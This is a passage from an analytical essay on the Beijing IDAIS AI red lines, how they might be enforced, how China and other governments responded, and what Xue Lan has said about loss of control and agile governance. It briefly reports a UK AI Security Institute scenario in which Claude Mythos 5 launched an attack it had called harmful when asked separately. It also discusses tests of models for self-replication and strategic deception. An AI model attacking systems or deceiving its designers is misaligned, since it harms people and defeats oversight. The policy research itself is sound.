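### Whether the wording can be enforced

Regulators could not apply the Beijing statement's terms "unduly" and "consistently" without further definition. An agent that runs a company's advertising is supposed to increase the company's influence, but the statement does not specify when that increase becomes undue, or how often a system must mislead its designers before the deception counts as consistent. The World Economic Forum (2025), which cites the Beijing statement, gives simpler examples of red lines, including unauthorised self-replication and breaking into computer systems.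 A rule against break-ins would be easier to apply to a case like the one in July because it would not require estimating financial loss.

The Beijing signatories partly answered this by asking researchers to find ways to "operationalize these red lines prior to there being a meaningful risk" of a breach. On this reading, "unduly" is a placeholder for now, to be replaced by a measurable standard. It was reasonable to leave that work to researchers, because a two-day meeting could agree on which dangers to worry about but could hardly settle how to measure them.

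The Shanghai AI Laboratory, which helped host the 2025 dialogue, worked with Concordia AI on a framework of red lines and early-warning indicators for self-replication, strategic deception, uncontrolled AI research and other risks. An accompanying report describes tests of 18 leading models for signs that they had crossed the lines. The framework and tests are close to what the Beijing signatories had asked for.

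Other tests can measure risk without showing whether a model has crossed a red line. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) grades nine developers on their models' risks, from 73.5 for Anthropic to 17.9 for Mistral, but sets no score at which a model counts as having crossed a line. One of its tests for loss of control asks models multiple-choice questions about whether they want power, resources or survival. Such answers are weak evidence of how a model will act. When the UK AI Security Institute replayed its July scenario, Claude Mythos 5 attacked even though it often said, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful.

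More precise red lines also have drawbacks. Researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) disagreed about whether red lines would work, and even supporters found "autonomous self-improvement" hard to define. For example, AI that makes a compiler slightly faster is, in a sense, improving AI. One participant warned that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger that prompted it. Another feared that lines drawn too early would hold back beneficial work. Governments would also argue over where to draw them. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, written at Tsinghua, Dong calls it naive to expect verification to remove all politics from technology.

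The vagueness objection is therefore right if the Beijing text is read as a rule, but weaker if it is read as a plan. The plan's main problem is that the signatories wanted the tests ready before the danger arrived, but by 2026 AI was approaching or crossing some of the red lines while researchers were still working out how to measure them.

### What officials and governments did

*Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, published by FAR.AI, reports that the senior Chinese officials who heard the Beijing statement "expressed enthusiasm" about it. FAR.AI was an organiser and had reason to report a warm reception. Its account names one of the executives present, Kai-Fu Lee of the Chinese developer 01.ai, but none of the officials. The discussion focused on the need for international cooperation, which is the easiest part of the statement for a government to support.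 The officials' enthusiasm therefore does not mean that they accepted registration or an international audit of Chinese law.

IDAIS reports that the scientists in Shanghai met senior officials and technology executives, presented the statement and stressed the need for global coordination, but it does not describe how the officials or executives responded.

Around the same time, Geoffrey Hinton also had his own meetings with Chen Jining, the Communist Party secretary of Shanghai and a member of the Politburo, and Long Teng, a vice minister of science and technology, according to Concordia AI. Chen spoke of "coordinating development with safety", and Long said that China attached great importance to both. Neither official readout specifies which AI risks they discussed.

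No government appears to have adopted the Beijing red lines. The closest Chinese document from that summer is the Global AI Governance Action Plan, which the World AI Conference released in Shanghai just after the dialogue. It calls for risk testing, emergency response and shared information about threats, which resemble the Venice proposals. But Concordia AI's summary of the plan's safety provisions includes no red lines, and the central government did not issue the plan directly. The *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (Jiemian, 2026) supports human control of AI only as a general principle. Xi Jinping mentioned loss of control in his speech at that conference, but contributors to DigiChina's *Forum* could not tell whether he meant what AI safety researchers mean by it.

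At the Boao Forum, an annual conference in Hainan, Chinese government advisers urged the government to set a different kind of red line for AI because of threats to jobs and data security, according to Ji's *Job fears, security risks spark call for Chinese government ‘red lines’*.

Elsewhere, existing prohibitions mostly restrict what people may do with AI. The Verge's *A ‘global call for AI red lines’ sounds the alarm* (2025) cited the European Union's bans on certain uses and an understanding between the United States and China that humans should control nuclear weapons. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that national rules poorly match the international debate, which mostly concerns dangerous capabilities and proof from developers before release.

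In September 2025, more than 200 public figures and experts backed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which asked governments for an international agreement on clear and verifiable red lines. Ten months later, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) described efforts to reach such an agreement as "still in very early stages". The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had said in January that they would favour slower development but doubted that countries could agree on it.

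## What Xue Lan says himself and how much weight he carries in China

Xue's own speeches, interviews and articles are better evidence of what he would emphasise than a joint statement is. Several of them are available to English readers only in translation, so small differences in wording do not mean much.

### Warnings in 2024

In March 2024, the month of the Beijing dialogue, Xue joined a public panel in Beijing with two others who had attended the dialogue. Bit Wise (2024) translated the discussion for the newsletter ChinaTalk in *Where Does China Stand in the AI Wave?* Zhang Hongjiang, founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, said he had heard that 95% of research and development spending on nuclear plant equipment goes to safety. He asked whether AI developers shouldn't spend 10% or 15% on safety, since AI might also lead to human extinction.

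The moderator then asked Xue whether open source could serve as a safeguard. Xue answered that people who intend harm will find a way with open or closed models, so regulation that stops them matters more. Later he called for a global mechanism to prevent and control risks. He did not name a share of spending, although he had already co-signed the preprint's demand for a third. Nobody had asked him for a figure, so the omission is only weak evidence that he cared less about that demand.

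He also said that open source "should be encouraged", at least in basic research. That is hard to reconcile with the Beijing statement, because its signatories wanted governments to be able to stop dangerous models from spreading, and a developer cannot recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

On 1 April he spoke to a Chinese conference on the digital economy. Most of the speech, which Geopolitechs (2024) translated, dealt with the weaknesses of China's AI industry, such as its shortage of advanced chips. But he also asked whether artificial general intelligence could become uncontrollable and threaten the survival of human society. He said few people in the field had worried much about this in 2020, but ChatGPT had changed their minds by making such systems seem closer.

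Xue told the same audience that he had recently worked with well-known experts on a paper submitted to *Science*. He summarised it as a warning that the world had reached a critical stage and had to push for global governance of AI. This is the closest he comes to describing "Managing extreme AI risks" himself, and he does not mention safety cases, licensing or the one-third demand.

Apart from the Shanghai dialogue, Xue's main appearance in July 2025 was at the World AI Conference. According to Tsinghua University, he presented a report there on making global AI governance more inclusive and equitable.

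### Capitol Hill and agile governance

Senator Bernie Sanders invited Xue to a panel in Washington on the existential threat from AI in spring 2026. Xue and Zeng Yi, dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, joined by video from Beijing. Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists* (2026) dates the panel to 29 April, and I-AIIG's *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026) dates it to 30 April. Both are right, because it was evening in Washington and seven the next morning in Beijing. Axios' *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China* (2026) describes Sanders as breaking with the view, common in both American parties, that AI is a race against China.

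The transcript is in Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*. Sanders asked the other three panellists whether AI threatened the human race, and all three agreed it did. He instead asked Xue whether countries had responded effectively. Xue said their efforts were fragmented and gave three reasons: the risks are uncertain, geopolitics keeps the major AI powers apart, and technology changes much faster than the rules for it. Scholars of regulation call this last one the pacing problem. Xue did not estimate the chance of a catastrophe or explain how one might happen.

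Zeng, however, implied that Xue had joined a statement saying that "we should stop superintelligence". He apparently meant the October 2025 open letter that calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely (quoted in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*). The Future of Life Institute, which organised the letter, names Andrew Yao among the prominent signatories but not Xue, and Zeng's remark alone is too loose to establish that Xue signed. If he did, he has endorsed something stronger than anything in the *Science* paper.

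Xue spent his longest answer on agile governance, his remedy for the pacing problem. He had more time to explain it in June, when Kuo interviewed him in Dalian for the Sinica podcast (*Agile Governance*). Regulators normally study a problem thoroughly, consult experts and the people affected, and then issue a comprehensive rule. Xue argued that AI changes before they finish, so they should act early, accept that the rule will have gaps, and revise it.

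Agile governance also changes how regulators treat companies. Xue wants the two sides to stop playing "cat and mouse" and look for risks together, because a company may not know what worries the regulator, and the regulator may not know what the technology can do. He also wants regulators to prefer light tools. In the version of his answers that his institute published, I-AIIG's *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026), he advises against heavy punishment "when nudge may work, except for clear danger to public interests".

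Xue offered China as an example. It began with general principles, passed laws on data and cybersecurity, and then wrote narrower rules, including temporary measures for generative AI, as new products appeared. Companies added voluntary safety commitments. He told Sanders that the system "still has weaknesses and problems here and there".

This method works when people can recover from mistakes. If a chatbot rule has a gap, some people see harmful content and the regulator closes the gap the following year. Nobody could correct the mistake that way after losing control of an AI system. Xue's exception for clear danger to the public might cover such a system, but regulators would have to recognise the danger in advance.

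### Loss of control in the summer and autumn of 2026

Xue came closer to the paper's concerns in July, in an interview with the Communist Party newspaper People's Daily that Pekingnology (2026) translated. He divided the risks of AI into misuse, loss of control, and systemic effects on society. He called loss of control "the most concerning" and said that both it and misuse had already begun to emerge. Society might once have had decades to absorb a new technology, he said, but AI could arrive "like a tsunami". He therefore wanted governments to prepare in advance, which is quite different from learning by doing.

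He also insisted that humanity must keep ultimate control of AI systems. He then brought up a pause himself, saying that a growing number of people in the industry were asking whether it was time for one. When the interviewer asked if a pause could work, Xue replied that AI might begin to improve itself continuously without human engineers, and that nobody could then know how capable it would become. The interviewer remarked that this would take people out of the loop, and Xue called it a stage "that must be avoided". He did not say whether a pause could work or whether he wanted one.

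A speech by Xue that a Tsinghua institute published on 30 July has a very different emphasis. In Pekingnology's translation, *Xue Lan on AI Governance* (2026), which he revised himself, he compares today's language models to the engines of the first cars. Cars changed society only after it had built roads and petrol stations and introduced insurance, driving licences and traffic laws, and he says AI likewise needs data centres, liability rules, safety audits and public trust. He says people should keep final authority over decisions, but the speech is about how to get AI used, and he does not discuss systems escaping control.

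In October he published *人工智能全球治理的现状与机遇* ("The State of Global AI Governance and Its Opportunities"), his fullest recent account of what governments should do together. He argues that existing arrangements lack a middle layer with both legitimacy and the power to carry out decisions. In his view, the United Nations has legitimacy but is slow and short of resources, while summits set agendas but don't bind anyone. Although he advocates partnership with companies, he says industry self-regulation is flexible but lacks public accountability.

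Xue sees the new World AI Cooperation Organization as a step towards filling this gap. China launched it in Shanghai in July with 29 founding members, and eight more countries had joined by the time he wrote. He had told People's Daily that it would complement the UN and that anyone who thought China wanted to replace the UN was mistaken. In the article, he makes the UN the main channel for helping poorer countries build their own AI. Standards bodies and research institutes would handle technical questions, and the great powers would discuss the most sensitive matters among themselves. The UN is therefore central to his overall plan, but less so for frontier AI.

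He wants the new organisation's first working groups to deal with weapons of mass destruction, attacks on critical infrastructure and loss of control. He also wants countries to recognise each other's safety tests, since a model can now pass in one system and fail in another. He expected the first round of talks between China and the United States to prioritise a way of notifying each other about risks from frontier models. The article cites a call for a pause by Anthropic's chief executive, but only as a sign of growing alarm.

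### His own words beside the signed texts

| Subject | Texts he signed | His own words |
|---|---|---|
| Human control | Developers must show that systems will stay within set limits | Humanity must keep ultimate control |
| Self-improvement | None without explicit human approval and assistance | A cycle without human engineers must be avoided |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | Red lines | Subjects for the first international working groups |
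| Finding risks | The developer must prove safety | Government and companies look together |
| Enforcement | Licensing, liability and power to halt work | Light tools first; heavy penalties for clear public danger |
| Pause | Governments should be ready to halt dangerous work | Reports the calls for one without taking a position |
| Safety spending | At least a third of the research budget | No figure |
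| International checks | An audit that decides access to markets | Mutual recognition of safety tests |

Xue names most of the same dangers as the texts he signed, and his October article repeats three of the Beijing statement's concerns almost as a list. He says much less than those texts about forcing companies to do anything. Under agile governance, a regulator who suspects a problem starts by talking to the developer rather than ordering a halt.

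The two approaches can be combined. A government could use light rules for ordinary AI products and demand safety cases from the few frontier developers, and "Managing extreme AI risks" also calls for sparing small, predictable models. Xue has not set out that division in his speeches and interviews, so it is only a guess that he would accept it. His October article criticises the European Union for postponing its obligations on high-risk systems to the end of 2027, and the United States for deregulating, so he does not favour weak rules everywhere.

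### How far the audience explains the differences

Xue seems to warn about extinction more readily in China than abroad, even though such warnings are welcome abroad. He asked a Chinese academic audience whether AI could threaten human survival, and he wrote in a Party newspaper that loss of control was the most concerning risk. In Washington, at a meeting about existential risk, he mostly described Chinese regulation, partly because of what Sanders asked him. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* finds the same pattern among other Chinese experts, many of whose warnings come from speeches in Chinese that nobody promoted in English.

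He does talk about governments differently depending on his audience. He admitted weaknesses in China's system to a US senator, but praised Xi Jinping's "vision and foresight" in People's Daily and said there was little reason to expect more from the United States. In Washington he said he wanted the two countries to find "safe zones" for cooperation. In the October article, written for Chinese readers, he accused leading technology powers of using the language of governance to disguise a technological blockade.

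Xue may have been silent on a pause because China's leaders want AI to drive economic growth, and a Party newspaper would be an awkward place for a government adviser to propose stopping its development. His silence there is therefore weak evidence that he opposes a pause. His stated preference for light regulation is more likely to be sincere, because he described it in much the same way to the Senate panel and on a foreign podcast.

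### The case that his signature matters

Xue has access that most signatories lack. He advises the State Council, and both Broadband Breakfast and Kuo described him in 2026 as chair of the national expert committee on AI governance. The October article also confirms that he was still dean of Schwarzman College. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), which draws on dozens of interviews, explains that policy ideas often reach Chinese leaders mainly through academics.

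Besides signing statements, Xue chaired the expert committee when it published ethical norms in 2021 that called for AI to remain under human control at all times. He was also the lead drafter of a report on AI safety as a global public good, which several Chinese institutions issued in July 2024.

Xue then helped to create the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which describes itself as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. He introduced it at an event beside the Paris AI summit in February 2025, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. (MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) gives June as the founding date, but that is the month in which Singer and colleagues published their study.)

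The text handed out at the launch, which Singer and colleagues reprint, is the best evidence that ideas from the dialogues reached a Chinese institution. It contains requests for scientific consensus on red lines, for ways to curb the spread and operation of dangerous models, and for "early warning thresholds" for systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks. The first two requests resemble parts of the Beijing statement, and the third resembles part of the Venice statement. The Chinese version of the third request is softer, because it mentions early warning about such systems but not thresholds.

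Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed safety commitments drawn up by an industry alliance that a government ministry guides. Xue told Sanders that "we organized" companies to sign an updated version in Shanghai in 2025.

In his keynote at the World AI Conference on 17 July 2026, Xi Jinping called for measures "to forestall loss of control" and for systems of monitoring, early warning and emergency response, as quoted by MIRI. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies writes in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* that this was his first known reference to loss of control as a risk specific to AI. Another contributor, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, expects stricter testing of models before release.

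### The case for caution

An adviser can propose ideas to officials, but the officials decide what to do with them. Singer and colleagues judge that the people behind CnAISDA hold a minority position in policy circles, where the main concerns are development and competitiveness. They think the government backed the association largely because it wanted China to take part in international discussions. The association can serve that purpose without changing any rules for Chinese companies.

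CnAISDA had few means to do so as of June 2025. It was a network of existing institutions, apparently without its own staff, research teams or budget. It did not test models, though some of its members did. Britain's institute had over 100 staff and about £50 million a year. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, wrote that CnAISDA had government support, but Singer and colleagues could not establish which ministry, if any, backed it. Its website was only in English, which fits a body that mainly addresses foreigners.

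Xi's words are also open to more than one reading. Arcesati points out that "control" in Chinese policy can mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. She finds it unclear whether Chinese leaders worry about alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. Most of the technical argument in the signed texts is about alignment. An essay in the Party's main theory journal the day before the speech suggested a broader meaning, preserving human judgement and power. Xue uses both the broader meaning and the technical one. He told People's Daily that people must never hand value judgements to AI, which fits the essay, but his warning about self-improving systems is closer to the *Science* paper.

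Even if Xi meant exactly what the signatories meant, he could have reached that view without their influence. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, another DigiChina contributor, sees a real shift towards safety but attributes it to the progress of Chinese models. While Chinese models lagged, leaders could treat the dangers of frontier AI as distant. Now that China is close to the frontier and wants to lead internationally, it has its own reasons to discuss those dangers.

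### Influence or coincidence

Two weeks after the Sanders panel, Donald Trump said that he and Xi had "talked about possibly working together for guardrails" on AI (Wong, 2026, *Can China and the U.S. Work Together on Preventing Human Extinction?*). The timing alone proves little, and nobody has shown that the panel had anything to do with it.

A better test is whether officials adopted something distinctive from the signed texts. Human control was not distinctive to them, because Xue's committee had called for it in 2021, two years before he signed the preprint. If Xue influenced Xi's phrase, he probably did so through the committee and not through *Science* or the dialogues. Monitoring, early warning and emergency response are ordinary terms in emergency planning, and the Politburo had used nearly the same formula after a study session in April 2025. Singer and colleagues took that session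 as a sign that the CnAISDA group might be influencing the leadership. The session came two months after the group's launch in Paris, but the Party had already made AI safety supervision a goal in July 2024.

Safety cases and the one-third demand would be much stronger evidence, because few people would arrive at them independently, but neither appears in the CnAISDA text or in the passages of Xi's speech that MIRI quotes. Red lines reached CnAISDA, but no one has documented them going further. Since July 2026 it has also become harder to tell who is following whom. Xue's October article presents Xi's speech as the framework for global governance and builds his own proposals on it.

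Xue is more likely to have influenced the style of Chinese regulation. Kuo calls him one of the intellectual architects of agile governance, and China's rules for generative AI resemble that approach. Ministries issued them quickly, labelled them temporary and softened the draft before the rules took effect in 2023. But Singer and colleagues connect that softening with the leadership's wish to revive the economy after the pandemic lockdowns, which would have been a reason for lighter rules whatever Xue advised.
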